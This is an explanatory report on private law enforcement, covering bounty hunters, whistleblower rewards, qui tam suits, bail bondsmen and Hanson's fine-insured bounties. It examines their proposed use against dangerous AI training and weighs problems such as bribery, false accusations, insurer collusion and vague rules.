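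Suppose each experiment does $28 million of expected harm. A public agency should then raise the detection rate to 50 percent, where the expected fine is $20 million, and stop. Deterring one more laboratory would prevent $28 million of harm, but it would cost $8 million and give up a gain of $20 million.

At a 50 percent detection rate, fifty laboratories go ahead and 25 pay the fine. If hunters keep the fines, they collect $1 billion for work that costs $400 million, so more hunters join. They stop joining only when the detection rate reaches 80 percent, where 16 convictions bring in $640 million and enforcement costs the same amount. According to this theory, most of the extra $240 million spent on enforcement is wasted, though a legislature that wanted to stop all the experiments might consider it worthwhile.

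Polinsky's solution is to separate the bounty from the fine. If laboratories still pay $40 million but hunters receive only $16 million of it, 25 convictions just cover the $400 million cost, and hunters have no reason to go beyond 50 percent.

| Expected harm per experiment | Best detection rate | Rate if hunters keep the $40 million fine | Bounty that would produce the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
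| $28 million | 50% | 80% | $16 million |
| $44 million | 90% | 80% | $80 million |
| $48 million or more | 100% | 80% | No bounty is large enough |

Hunters enforce too little when the harm is greater. At a 90 percent detection rate, only ten laboratories would still break the rule, and the nine resulting convictions would bring in $360 million, half of what hunters would spend to obtain them. If everyone were deterred, hunters would have nobody to convict and would earn nothing. Polinsky therefore finds that public enforcement is better once the harm is large enough, even if officials are much more expensive than hunters. This seriously limits the use of hunters for technologies that could cause a catastrophe, since the state would want almost no violations.

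A firm with a monopoly on hunting violators would do even less. In this example, it would never catch more than half of them, whatever the bounty, because convictions peak at 25 when it catches half. Catching a larger share would deter so many offenders that total convictions would fall.

### What a hunter might do for the money

If the bounty is $16 million and the fine is $40 million, a laboratory could offer a hunter $25 million to keep quiet, and both would gain. Landes and Posner note that other hunters could still report the violation, so paying for silence makes sense mainly when one hunter has all the evidence. If the bounty is $80 million instead, a laboratory could break the rule deliberately, pay the $40 million fine and split the bounty with a friend who reported it.

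A bounty hunter can also make money by inventing an offence, accusing an innocent person or talking someone into a crime. Landes and Posner thought false accusations would usually be a poor investment, because true ones are easier to prove, and noted that public police commit the same abuses. They also described a hunter who lets a planned crime happen because the penalty for the completed crime is larger. If the crime involved a dangerous virus, waiting could be worse than the other abuses, which harm only the accused. A state could reduce the temptation to wait by paying as much for proof of preparations as for proof of the finished experiment.

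Hanson would use bounties much more widely. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he proposes that bounty hunters replace government detectives and prosecutors for most crimes. The bounty for each crime would rise slowly until someone took the case, so the state would pay little for easy cases and more for hard ones. The rising bounty gives hunters another reason to wait, though one who waits too long may lose the case to a rival.

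### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act already separates the bounty from the penalty. When an informer, called a relator, sues over fraud against the government, the defendant can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If the Justice Department takes over the case, the relator normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If the department declines and the relator wins alone, the share is 25 to 30 percent, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025).

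Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act also reached a record of more than $6.8 billion, including more than $5.3 billion from relators' suits, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.7 billion of the total involved health care.

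Cases that the government declined to join produced $2.29 billion, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* by TAF Coalition, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers. But most of this is one $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson. The company has appealed, and the government has not yet received the money, according to TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

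Suppose a laboratory obtains a $3 million federal grant by falsely certifying that it does no dangerous gain-of-function research. If a court treats the whole grant as the government's loss, the laboratory owes $9 million before penalties. A technician who proves the case could receive between $1.35 million and $2.7 million. The reward depends on the size of the grant, not the danger of the research. Proving the same fraud over a far more dangerous experiment with a $300,000 grant would earn the technician a tenth as much, and reporting an experiment that used only private money would earn nothing.

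The Florida case that threatened the whole system began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several insurers. She alleged that they had exaggerated how ill patients were to collect more from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The government declined to take over the case. The judge dismissed her suit, objecting that she had "appointed herself" to a federal office.

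The appeals court that revived the suit in September 2026 held that a relator is not a federal officer, because the role ends with the case, as National Law Review explains. It sent back to the lower court the objections based on the president's executive power and duty to see that the laws are carried out. Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* predicts a petition to the Supreme Court. Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned the suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have said the court should consider the issue in a suitable case, according to Mondaq. For now, relators can still sue. If the court ruled against them, the government could probably still pay for tips, because officials would decide whether to bring each case.

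### Paying for tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays informers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their tips lead to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in the year to September 2026, up from about $60 million to 48 people the year before.

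Informers cannot go to court themselves if the SEC does nothing. The agency brought 348 enforcement actions in 2026, 24 percent fewer than in 2025, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The total it won in penalties and repayments fell from $17.9 billion to about $1.1 billion. Because awards come out of the money collected, they may shrink in later years even if the tips are just as good.

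Rewards also bring in many useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Sending a tip takes almost no effort. Under Becker and Stigler's plan, someone who brought a bad case would pay for it, but an SEC informer with a bad tip usually just receives no award. The agency can permanently ban people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in 2025.

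The SEC's other rules address several of the abuses that Landes and Posner described. In 2025 it cut eight awards because the informer had waited too long to report and four because the informer had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. It usually pays the full 30 percent when the award would be $5 million or less, which makes smaller rewards more predictable. But the informer still bears the risk that the offender cannot pay. One person whose information saved investigators much time had received nothing when the SEC issued its order, because the agency had collected no money.

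The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found some evidence that rewards help expose fraud. They studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, but only 14 percent in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also covered only exposed frauds, so it cannot show what share of all frauds employees reported.

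### Bail bondsmen and thief-takers

American bail bondsmen hunt people whom the courts have already identified. When a judge sets bail at $6,000, a defendant who lacks the money can pay a bondsman about $600 to guarantee it. If the defendant doesn't come to court, the bondsman usually has 90 to 180 days to find the fugitive before forfeiting the $6,000. Suppose a bondsman guarantees bail for 100 such defendants and 20 run away. The fees bring in $60,000, but the bondsman would forfeit $120,000 if nobody found the fugitives, so he or she has to bring back ten of them to break even.

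The economists Alex Tabarrok and Eric Helland studied 36,231 felony defendants released between 1988 and 1996. Tabarrok reports in *The Bounty Hunter's Pursuit of Justice* that defendants bailed out by a commercial bondsman were 28 percent less likely to miss court than those released on their own promise to return, and 18 percent less likely than those who had left a deposit with the court. Among defendants who fled, those pursued by bounty hunters were 50 percent less likely to be free a year later.

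Bondsmen choose their clients, which could make their results look better than they are. Helland and Tabarrok tried to correct for this by comparing similar defendants, but a bondsman may know things that are not in court records, such as whether a defendant's mother has offered her house as security. That knowledge also helps make bondsmen effective. Critics object that defendants who attend every hearing still do not get back the fee they paid the bondsman, and that bondsmen profit from high bail.

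A bondsman gains nothing by inventing a missed court date, because courts keep a record of them, but English thief-takers in the eighteenth century could profit by inventing crimes. England had no professional police, and the government offered large rewards for convicting people of serious crimes. A highway robber's conviction paid £40, more than a labourer earned in a year. In 1754 an investigation exposed Stephen McDaniel's gang, which had persuaded two young men to rob one of its own members and then turned them in for the reward.

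Friedman explains in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the 18th Century* that the rewards also made honest prosecutions harder, because jurors knew that witnesses expected a share of the money and trusted them less. He says that the government largely abandoned the rewards in the early 1750s, though some survived until 1818. Private prosecution lasted much longer, and Friedman argues that it worked reasonably well, partly because accused thieves often paid their victims to drop the charges. Those payments were illegal in serious cases, but they punished the thief and rewarded the victim for bringing the case.

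A thief-taker's evidence was often only testimony against a poor defendant. Proof of a banned experiment would probably include purchase records, samples and computer files, which are harder to fake than testimony. But an employee could secretly run the experiment and then report the laboratory for the reward. A bounty law for research would therefore need to deny payment to anyone who helped cause the violation, and investigators would have to find out who ordered the work.

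### Leaving enforcement entirely to private plaintiffs

Texas went further in 2021 with SB 8, an abortion law that state officials were not allowed to enforce. Almost anyone else could sue a person who performed or assisted in an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. A successful plaintiff would receive at least $10,000 for each abortion, plus legal costs, while a defendant who won could not recover costs from the plaintiff.

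The drafters chose this design partly to avoid court review. Opponents of a new law can usually ask a federal judge to stop officials from enforcing it, but SB 8 gave them no obvious official to sue. In December 2021 the US Supreme Court allowed clinics to proceed only against a few licensing officials. Three months later the Texas Supreme Court ruled that those officials could not enforce the law either, which ended that challenge.

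The number of abortions in Texas fell by about half in the law's first month, although hardly anyone had sued. A clinic that performed 100 prohibited abortions risked owing at least $1 million, and would have had to pay its own lawyers even if it won every case. Polinsky's result that private enforcers need violations to earn a living seems not to apply here, because clinics operated openly and potential plaintiffs did not have to spend anything on keeping watch. The same threat would deter a secret laboratory much less.

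The best-known suit was against a doctor who had publicly admitted breaking the law. In December 2022 a Texas judge dismissed it because the plaintiff had suffered no injury. A second Texas law, passed in 2025, lets private plaintiffs seek at least $100,000 from people who supply abortion pills. Plaintiffs with no family connection to the case keep a tenth of that, and the rest goes to charity. This resembles Polinsky's idea of a high penalty with a smaller bounty.

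### Informers on chip smuggling and AI

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which US Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report illegal exports of advanced chips. Informers would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, much as they do from the SEC, and the bill would protect them from retaliation.

Bounties suit chip smuggling fairly well. Resellers, freight companies and data-centre staff all handle a shipment, and any of them may notice that the chips have gone to the wrong country. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale worth $50 million could lead to a $100 million fine and a reward of $10 million to $30 million.

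But if the smuggler is a shell company in another country, officials may never collect the fine, and an informer who is owed a share of it would receive nothing. Hanson's scheme deals with this by requiring insurance against fines, though smugglers would presumably avoid buying it. The state could instead pay a fixed reward for chips that officials seize or shipments they stop. That would also reward people for reporting before the chips arrived.

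The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid AI companies to punish employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public, but it offers informers no reward. A worker whose employer retaliated could complain to the Labor Department, and later go to federal court, to seek reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to make workers give up these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

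Laws that protect informers reduce their losses, but even a full remedy may leave an informer worse off than someone who kept quiet. Suppose an engineer at an AI company expects that reporting a violation will cost $3 million in lost pay, shares and future jobs. If the engineer has a 50 percent chance of recovering $2 million under the protection law, reporting still costs $2 million on average. Now suppose the company has refused a required audit for 100 days and owes $1 million a day, the maximum fine in the FRONTIER Act, for a total of $100 million. If that act also paid informers 20 percent of the fine, the engineer could receive $20 million. Even a one-in-five chance of that reward would be worth $4 million on average, twice the expected loss.

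Informers can earn a reward only by reporting a violation that carries a fine. The protection bill also covers warnings about serious dangers that may not involve any violation, which matters while few laws govern how to build AI safely. An engineer who believed that a new model could escape its developer's control might not qualify for a reward, but would still need protection to speak up. If Congress paid only for proof of violations, employees might also spend more effort looking for missed audits and late reports than for dangers that the law had not yet defined.

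## Fine-insured bounties against dangerous research

Robin Hanson described his scheme of fine-insured bounties in a January 2018 blog post, *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, and other writers have since proposed using it to stop AI research that might lead to human extinction. No jurisdiction has tried the full scheme, so the case for it rests on theory and on experience with its separate parts.

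### Hanson's scheme

Hanson argues that ordinary lawsuits fail against people who plan carefully and hide themselves, their assets and the evidence. In slides for a talk, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, he dates the modern solution, state police and prisons, to around 1600. He objects that police protect one another and choose which crimes to pursue.

He would require everyone to carry insurance against fines, up to at least a few million dollars. Because someone could then always pay, fines would replace prison for nearly every crime. Private bounty hunters would investigate and prosecute crimes and collect a bounty for each conviction, but they would have to pay for any harm they did while doing so. The state would keep control of everything else, including the size of each fine and bounty.

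Full insurance would normally leave the client with little reason to obey the law. Hanson's short summary of the plan, *Who Vouches For You?*, addresses this through the insurance contract. If the client does not pay a fine, the insurer pays it and then punishes the client as the contract specifies. Clients could lower their premiums by accepting a curfew, an ankle bracelet or an insurer that reads their email, or by agreeing to prison, exile or even torture after a conviction. A group of friends could agree that all of them would be punished if any one of them were convicted.

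Someone with a long criminal record might get insurance only by agreeing to work at an isolated logging or mining camp, unless the state subsidised the premium. One reader objected that the plan treats freedom from forced labour as a favour to the poor instead of a right.

### One violation, from premium to payout

Suppose a legislature bans the training of AI models above a certain size. It estimates that each banned training run does $20 million of expected harm, that hunters will catch half the violators, and that hunters will spend an average of $10 million for each conviction. Hanson gives his rule for the fine in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019):

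fine = social harm ÷ chance of being caught + enforcement costs.

Here the fine is $20 million ÷ 0.5 + $10 million, or $50 million. Violators pay it half the time, so they pay an average of $25 million per violation. That equals the $20 million of harm plus the average of $5 million that hunters spend per violation.

If an insurer covers 200 AI laboratories and expects one of them to owe a $50 million fine each year, it has to charge an average annual premium of at least $250,000. A laboratory that lets the insurer read its computer logs might persuade it that the laboratory's own risk is only 1 in 2,000, which would cut its premium to $25,000.

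One of the other laboratories trains a banned model. An engineer there sells the training records to a bounty hunter for $2 million, and the hunter spends another $3 million on experts and lawyers. If several hunters have evidence, the right to prosecute might go to whoever files first. The court convicts the laboratory, and the insurer pays $50 million. The hunter receives a $10 million bounty, and the state keeps the other $40 million or uses some of it to compensate victims. The insurer's contract might then let it recover $15 million from the laboratory and shut down the laboratory's computers for a year. The hunter has made a $5 million profit, but it would break even if it spent the same amount on another case and found nothing.

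In this example, officials would find the chance of being caught hardest to estimate, because nobody counts the violations that hunters miss. Hanson suggests an experiment in which everyone would keep private records for about ten years and choose one of perhaps four levels of privacy. Every ten years or so, a lottery would pick one of about a hundred regions and put everyone there on the lowest level. Traders in a prediction market, where people bet on future events, would estimate the region's recorded crime rate with and without the loss of privacy. If they expected 30 recorded crimes with the loss and 10 without it, hunters were presumably catching about a third of offenders, and the fine should be about three times the harm.

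This might work for burglary, but secret training runs would be so rare that most regions would have none, whatever the level of privacy, and traders would have almost no past cases to learn from.

### Why the bounty should be smaller than the fine

As in Polinsky's model, bounty hunters keep joining until their average spending per conviction is close to the bounty, so the bounty roughly equals the cost of enforcement. The fine should be larger than the bounty because it also has to cover the harm.

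Hanson thinks the fine should usually be much larger than the bounty. Suppose the fine stayed at $50 million but the bounty was $45 million. With half the violators caught, the rule implies that each violation does only $2.5 million of harm, while hunters spend an average of $22.5 million pursuing it. Society would do better to legalise the activity, unless that made it more than ten times as common.

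Research that might kill millions of people could do so much harm that even an enormous bounty would be a small part of the fine. But when the fine is much larger than the bounty, the state profits from violations. In the example, it earns $40 million from every conviction, so officials might welcome them. Hanson would separate the people who set fines from those who spend the money.

### Applying the scheme only to extinction risks

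The website Extinction Bounties applies the idea to AI most fully. Its history of the idea, mentioned earlier, also lists Andrew Quinn's 2022 essay *AI Bounties Revisited* and describes a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, which argued that even a moderate fine would discourage AI research if any colleague could report the research.

Extinction Bounties argues that Hanson's full scheme is too powerful for everyday law. For minor offences, it argues, official discretion, patchy enforcement and occasional warnings protect privacy and keep punishments proportionate. It proposes bounties only against research that could end civilisation, such as unsafe AI, engineered pandemics and dangerous nanotechnology.

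The site also departs from Hanson on insurance. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* argues that the whole population need not be required to buy insurance, because hardly anyone will ever come close to building a dangerous AI. It leaves open whether software engineers should be required to. People who still could not pay after losing their jobs and houses would go to prison, where they might work remotely to pay off the rest.

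Shavell showed that if insurance were voluntary, many people with few assets would not buy it. The threat of prison still gives an individual researcher something to lose. A company would have less to lose unless the fines also fell on its staff, because it could put the banned work in a subsidiary with no assets.

The Extinction Bounties site is inconsistent about what share of the fine goes to the bounty hunter, which would affect who confesses and who takes a bribe. In *The Hook*'s hypothetical example, a $1,000 fine for littering goes entirely to the first person to report it. An insurer could cover that fine for $10 a year as long as fewer than 1 percent of its clients littered. In *The Catches*, a laboratory that secretly trains a dangerous model owes $50 million, and the hunter gets only $10 million.

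### The chance that a colleague informs

The most distinctive argument for bounties against AI research is that large projects need many people, any of whom could become an informant. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* compares a secret laboratory to a drug gang. Each member is safe while everyone keeps quiet, but the first to inform collects a bounty on each of the others. The site treats this as a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the rest.

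If each person has a chance *p* of informing in a given year, each keeps quiet with a chance of 1 − *p*. If *n* people decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one informs is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of informing | Each has a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
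| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A company would probably not keep a secret for long once a hundred people knew it, even if each of them was very loyal.

But colleagues don't decide independently, because they work for the same managers, hear the same arguments for the project and fear the same retaliation. Suppose that at half of all secret laboratories nobody would ever inform, while at the other half each employee has a 2 percent chance of informing. The average is still 1 percent. But the chance that someone informs at a laboratory of 100 falls from 63 percent to 43 percent, and it can't exceed 50 percent however many people work there.

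A race for the bounty could raise *p*, because an engineer who suspects that a colleague is about to inform has a reason to inform first. A larger team gives each engineer more colleagues to suspect. The bounty would have to be large enough, and the evidence good enough, to make informing worthwhile. Michael Bawduniak spent seven years collecting the evidence against the drug company Biogen that earned him about $266 million.

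A laboratory can also limit how many people know. If only eight of its hundred employees know that a training run is illegal, and each has a *p* = 1 percent chance of informing, the chance that at least one informs is about 8 percent. According to the site, so few people probably could not run a large project, which needs equipment and many kinds of specialist. This objection weakens as developers hand more of the work to AI agents, which have no use for a bounty.

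### From $82 billion to $1 million a day

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* starts from Hanson's idea that the fine should reflect the harm. It values a life at $10 million and multiplies by the 8.2 billion people alive in April 2025. Extinction would then cost $82 quadrillion, and an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would do

$10 million × 8.2 billion × 0.000001 = $82 billion

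of expected harm. At 1 in 1,000, the figure is $82 trillion. None of this counts the people who would have been born later.

The fine is $82 billion only if hunters catch every violator. If they catch half, Hanson's rule doubles it to $164 billion before enforcement costs. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, so no insurer could pay either amount.

The site concedes that nobody could impose such fines and proposes $1 million instead. It argues that talented young people have many other careers open to them, and few would choose one likely to bankrupt them within weeks. To stop a rich backer from treating the fine as a fee, hunters could file again for any later period in which the work continued, up to $1 million a day for each person.

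A calculation supports the site's view of individuals. If a secret laboratory pays a researcher $1 million a year more than any other employer would, the extra pay comes to $4,000 for each of 250 working days. A $1 million fine for each day's work outweighs that if bounty hunters have more than a 0.4 percent chance of proving that the researcher worked that day.

The company could offer to pay its employees' fines, but it couldn't keep paying them for long. If bounty hunters could prove every day's work, the fines for a hundred employees would total $100 million a day, and a company worth $20 billion would run out of money after 200 days.

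A fine of $1 million a day is a guess at what would deter people rather than a measure of harm. Yet Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* still promises fines that match the damage an AI catastrophe could do, so that developers bear the risk they create. Deterrence is a sensible aim for a ban, but the fine deters only people who care about the money. According to the site, some developers might consider it their moral duty to take the gamble.

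### Paying a hunter to keep quiet

The site's example of the $50 million fine also allows the kind of bribe that Landes and Posner described. The laboratory could offer the hunter $15 million for silence, which is more than the $10 million bounty and would save the laboratory or its insurer $35 million. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million would leave both sides better off.

*Bounty Hunter Blackmail* lists several obstacles to such deals. Another hunter might find the same evidence, or buy it from the one who has just promised to keep quiet. The hunter might have no evidence and be recording the conversation to get some. Because a hunter can always demand more money later, the insurer would want to spread the payments over many years.

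The risk from other hunters sets a limit on the price. If there is a 60 percent chance that someone else will report the laboratory anyway, one hunter's silence saves the insurer only $20 million on average. The deal still makes sense. It stops making sense when the chance exceeds 80 percent, because silence is then worth less than the $10 million bounty. In general, the chance has to exceed

1 − bounty ÷ fine.

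When only eight people know a secret, competition between hunters is unlikely to be that strong. A larger bounty would help, but it would also lead hunters to spend more.

Hanson would therefore ban such deals whenever the fine is much larger than the bounty, say more than three times as large. He would also ban most contact between hunters and insurers. A hunter who learned of a planned crime could then no longer sell a warning to the insurer, and would have more reason to wait for the crime and collect the bounty. Hanson accepts this drawback because he expects insurers to watch their own clients closely. Preventing a catastrophic training run would then depend heavily on the insurer's monitoring.

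He is less concerned about amateurs who come across evidence by chance and sell their silence, because they spend little on finding it and so add little to the cost of enforcement. But the amateur in an AI case would usually be an employee, and if the project buys an employee's silence, the work continues. Blackmail makes the project more expensive, which deters it somewhat, but a legislature that wanted to stop the work would also need to ban these deals.

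Another approach is to hide the size of the bounty. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, model an offender who can pay an investigator to destroy evidence. They show that the state can sometimes gain by randomly varying the investigator's reward and telling only the investigator the amount. Suppose three-quarters of hunters would secretly receive $2 million and the rest $34 million, which still averages $10 million. A $15 million bribe would then fail with one hunter in four, and the laboratory could not tell which. Ortner and Chassang add that random rewards are not always best, because the best scheme depends on what each side knows that the other doesn't.

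### Offenders who confess

Hanson would pay no bounty to offenders who turned themselves in, but he would lower their fine, because a confession saves the cost of hunting them and the fine no longer has to make up for violators who escape. In the earlier example, the fine for a prompt confession would fall from $50 million to about $20 million, the harm itself. Keeping quiet would cost an average of $25 million, so a laboratory that regretted a banned training run would do better to confess. If it thought the chance of being caught was only 30 percent, however, keeping quiet would cost an average of $15 million, less than confessing.

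Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* proposes letting offenders collect their own fines. *The Gist* illustrates the idea with a fictional drug dealer and his two runners, who hand over their records before a deadline. They pay their own fines to themselves and collect $100,000 for each of 17 other people, or $1.7 million in all.

The advantage of rewarding participants is that they know the most about a secret project. A rule that denied them any reward would leave many potential informers with nothing to gain. But the site's version would also reward someone for creating the violation. A founder could recruit 20 engineers for a banned project, report them all and collect $20 million, much as McDaniel's gang did with young robbers in the 1750s.

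The site calls a milder version of this person a "mole", who joins an existing project planning to expose it. It acknowledges that courts and insurers could hardly tell a mole from an opportunist. It says the damage to the informer's reputation would prevent anyone from doing this twice, but an informer who made $20 million the first time may not need to repeat it.

Insurance makes the problem worse. If the insurer pays the client's $1 million fine and the client then collects it as the informer, the client has made $1 million by confessing. Insurers would have to exclude fines for violations that their clients reported themselves. A better compromise might be to let junior participants earn bounties for reporting their superiors while still paying a reduced fine themselves.

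### Insurers who would prefer not to know

The insurer wants to prevent a violation, but once one has happened, it stands to lose $50 million if anyone finds out. A reader of *Who Vouches For You?* pointed out that an insurer might charge less to clients who kept no records, just as companies already destroy old documents to protect themselves in court.

Hanson would set higher fines for clients with more privacy. Suppose a violation does $20 million of harm, and hunters catch 80 percent of violators at laboratories with open records but only 20 percent at secretive ones. Before enforcement costs, the fine would be $25 million at an open laboratory and $100 million at a secretive one. The expected fine is $20 million per violation at both, so a laboratory wouldn't save money by being secretive. This works when the client declares its level of privacy in advance, but it doesn't stop an insurer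 from quietly deleting a file after discovering a crime, which is presumably why Hanson would also require everyone to keep records.

Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* replies that insurers would have no reason to protect reckless clients. They would raise premiums or drop the client, and hunters would notice when a laboratory lost its insurance. But Hanson suggests that the old insurer should remain liable for crimes that a client committed or planned before switching. Under that rule, an insurer that dropped a guilty client could alert hunters to a crime for which it would still have to pay the fine. It would do better to renew the policy and keep quiet, unless the discount for a prompt confession was large enough.

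*The Forward*, a story on the Extinction Bounties site, shows how this could go wrong. An insurer buys evidence that a chemical company is cutting corners on its containment work. Based on this evidence, it quotes a job applicant a premium of a quarter of her salary, and tells her it lacks the proof for a watertight case. The high premiums keep applicants away and the company goes bankrupt. But the insurer's executives then reportedly sell the evidence back to the founder in secret for much more than they paid. The neighbours never learn about the danger, and the founder never faces a court.

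### False accusations and unclear rules

*The Catches* argues that hunters have little reason to accuse innocent people, because they earn nothing without a conviction. That protection is weak when the bounty is large. If a hunter can bring a case for $200,000 and win $10 million, a 2 percent chance of success is enough to break even. Becker and Stigler proposed that losing hunters also pay the defendant's costs. If those costs were $1 million, the hunter would need about an 11 percent chance of success to break even.

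Hanson would treat faking evidence as a serious crime and expects courts to remain sceptical of both sides. Insurance would also help innocent defendants. An insurer facing a $50 million fine can afford good lawyers, so a hunter could not win just by outspending an engineer. But Hanson also suggests that courts could drop juries and accept a lower standard of proof, because he thinks private hunters are less likely than police to collude with judges. With bounties this large, those changes would encourage the weak cases that the other rules are meant to prevent.

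Innocent people are most at risk when it is unclear what the law forbids. *The Goal* says the details should probably stay "a little fuzzy". Existing AI models and products built on them would generally be legal, while training a more powerful model would probably be an offence. Unless the law fixed a date, each new model would change the threshold for an offence. But elsewhere on the site, one page lists precise scope as an advantage of the scheme, and *The Catches* warns that vague rules and huge fines could scare researchers away from legitimate work, including work on AI safety.

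Suppose five safety researchers want to spend 30 days training a model to study how AI systems deceive people. If a court later ruled the project illegal, they could owe $150 million, at $1 million per person per day. A 2 percent chance of that ruling would add $3 million to the cost of insuring a project that might cost only $500,000 to run. The researchers would probably drop the project, even though nobody intended to ban it.

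A legislature could define the offence by something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. Researchers could then check whether they were below the limit, though a developer might find a way to build a dangerous model without exceeding it. Alternatively, an agency could approve safety projects in advance and protect them from bounty hunters, but it would need the staff and expertise that the bounties were supposed to make unnecessary.

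### Developers who move abroad

A developer facing these fines could move to a country without them. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* favors a worldwide treaty or, failing that, a coalition that might include the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The list omits China, so even a successful coalition would not cover a major AI power.

The last option is for the United States to act alone and apply its fines to foreigners who do business with Americans, as it already does with its law against bribing foreign officials. Hunters anywhere in the world could send evidence. The fines could work against a company with American customers, bank accounts or suppliers, because a court could seize some of its money. A court could not collect from a laboratory with no assets within its reach, so a hunter who proved a case against one might never receive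 a bounty.

Extinction Bounties says that insurance would guarantee payment even from governments. But a government laboratory would have no reason to buy a policy from an insurer subject to a foreign court, and its own courts would probably not enforce the fine. Extinction Bounties also argues that fining foreign researchers is very unlikely to start a war, because only a few thousand people would be affected. A government that considered those people essential to its security might react strongly despite their small number.

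Extinction Bounties' *Next Steps* recommends trying the scheme first in areas with clear laws, measurable harm and known gaps in enforcement. A trial in one state could show how much hunters spend, how often they accuse innocent people and whether they make secret deals with insurers. A trial with $1,000 fines would show much less about whether insurers would pay, or even offer cover, when a single case could cost them billions.

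## Who holds the discretion once enforcement is private

A police officer who lets a speeding driver off with a warning is using discretion, the power to decide whether and how strictly to apply a rule. Supporters of private enforcement often want to reduce officials' discretion, because officials can use it to favour friends or spare powerful companies. But every scheme leaves somebody with choices to make, and the table shows who makes them. For comparison, the last row covers the federal government's informal review of new AI models in 2026.

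| Scheme | Who defines the violation | Who sets the amounts | Who may look away | Who can overrule or replace them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Legislatures and courts | Judges and juries | Victims, who may settle or never sue | Appeals courts |
| Insurance mandates | Legislature; insurers add conditions | Legislature sets the minimum cover, insurers set premiums | Insurers | A competing insurer, if there is one |
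| Surety bonds | Legislature or agency | Agency sets the bond, sureties set fees and collateral | Agency and sureties | Courts, mostly under contract law |
| Private certifiers | Government sets goals, certifiers choose tests | Statute sets fines, certifiers set fees | Certifiers | Government, by revoking a licence |
| Rewards for informers | Legislature | Statute sets a range; officials or judges choose within it | Informers, and officials who ignore tips | Courts |
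| Fine-insured bounties | Legislature | Legislature or agency, perhaps judges | Judges, and hunters who take bribes | Appeals courts; rival hunters can take up a dropped case |
| US model review, 2026 | Federal officials, by unpublished criteria | No fixed amounts, but a company can lose its market | Federal officials | Courts and Congress, with no set procedure |

### Competing hunters and powerful judges

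In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson argues that if enough bounty hunters competed for high enough rewards, only judges would keep much discretion. He blames much police misconduct on the "blue wall of silence", officers' habit of protecting one another. To break it, he would pay many competing hunters for proof of violations by anyone, including other hunters. Nobody could then quietly drop a case against the mayor's friend or neglect crime in poor districts.

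Suppose a well-connected laboratory has an 80 percent chance of persuading any one enforcer to drop a case. If a single agency enforces the law, the laboratory escapes 80 percent of the time. If five bounty hunters have the evidence and decide independently, it escapes only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and with ten hunters only 11 percent. But if only one hunter has the evidence, which is likely to be common when research is secret, the chance is 80 percent again.

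Judges would decide who was guilty, and Hanson suggests they might also set the fine and bounty in particular cases. A judge could then decide whether a laboratory owed anything and, if so, whether it owed $5 million or $50 million. Hanson also suggests dropping juries, which would remove one of the main checks on that power. A reader of his post objected that judges have often let people go for political or ethnic reasons. A rival hunter can take up a case that another hunter drops, but usually can't undo an acquittal. Hanson's bounties could also cover crimes by judges, though another judge would have to convict them.

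An earlier version of the plan, posted on Overcoming Bias, would give some of the remaining choices to traders. People would bet on whether each hunting firm could win a case, and the first firm whose odds passed a threshold would gain the right to prosecute. The court would detain a suspect when the market's odds of guilt passed another threshold. A laboratory facing a $50 million fine might be willing to lose a few million dollars betting against the hunters. Other traders could profit by betting the other way, but only if they knew enough about the case to see that the odds were wrong.

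Whoever sets the fines and bounties would have more power than the judges. If proving an offence costs $3 million, a $1 million bounty nearly legalises it, whatever the fine. Hanson considers this better than police discretion because the public can see the bounty. A government that doesn't want to enforce a law would have to reveal that by setting a low bounty. He concedes that citizens may prefer a hypocritical system that claims to punish something but rarely does.

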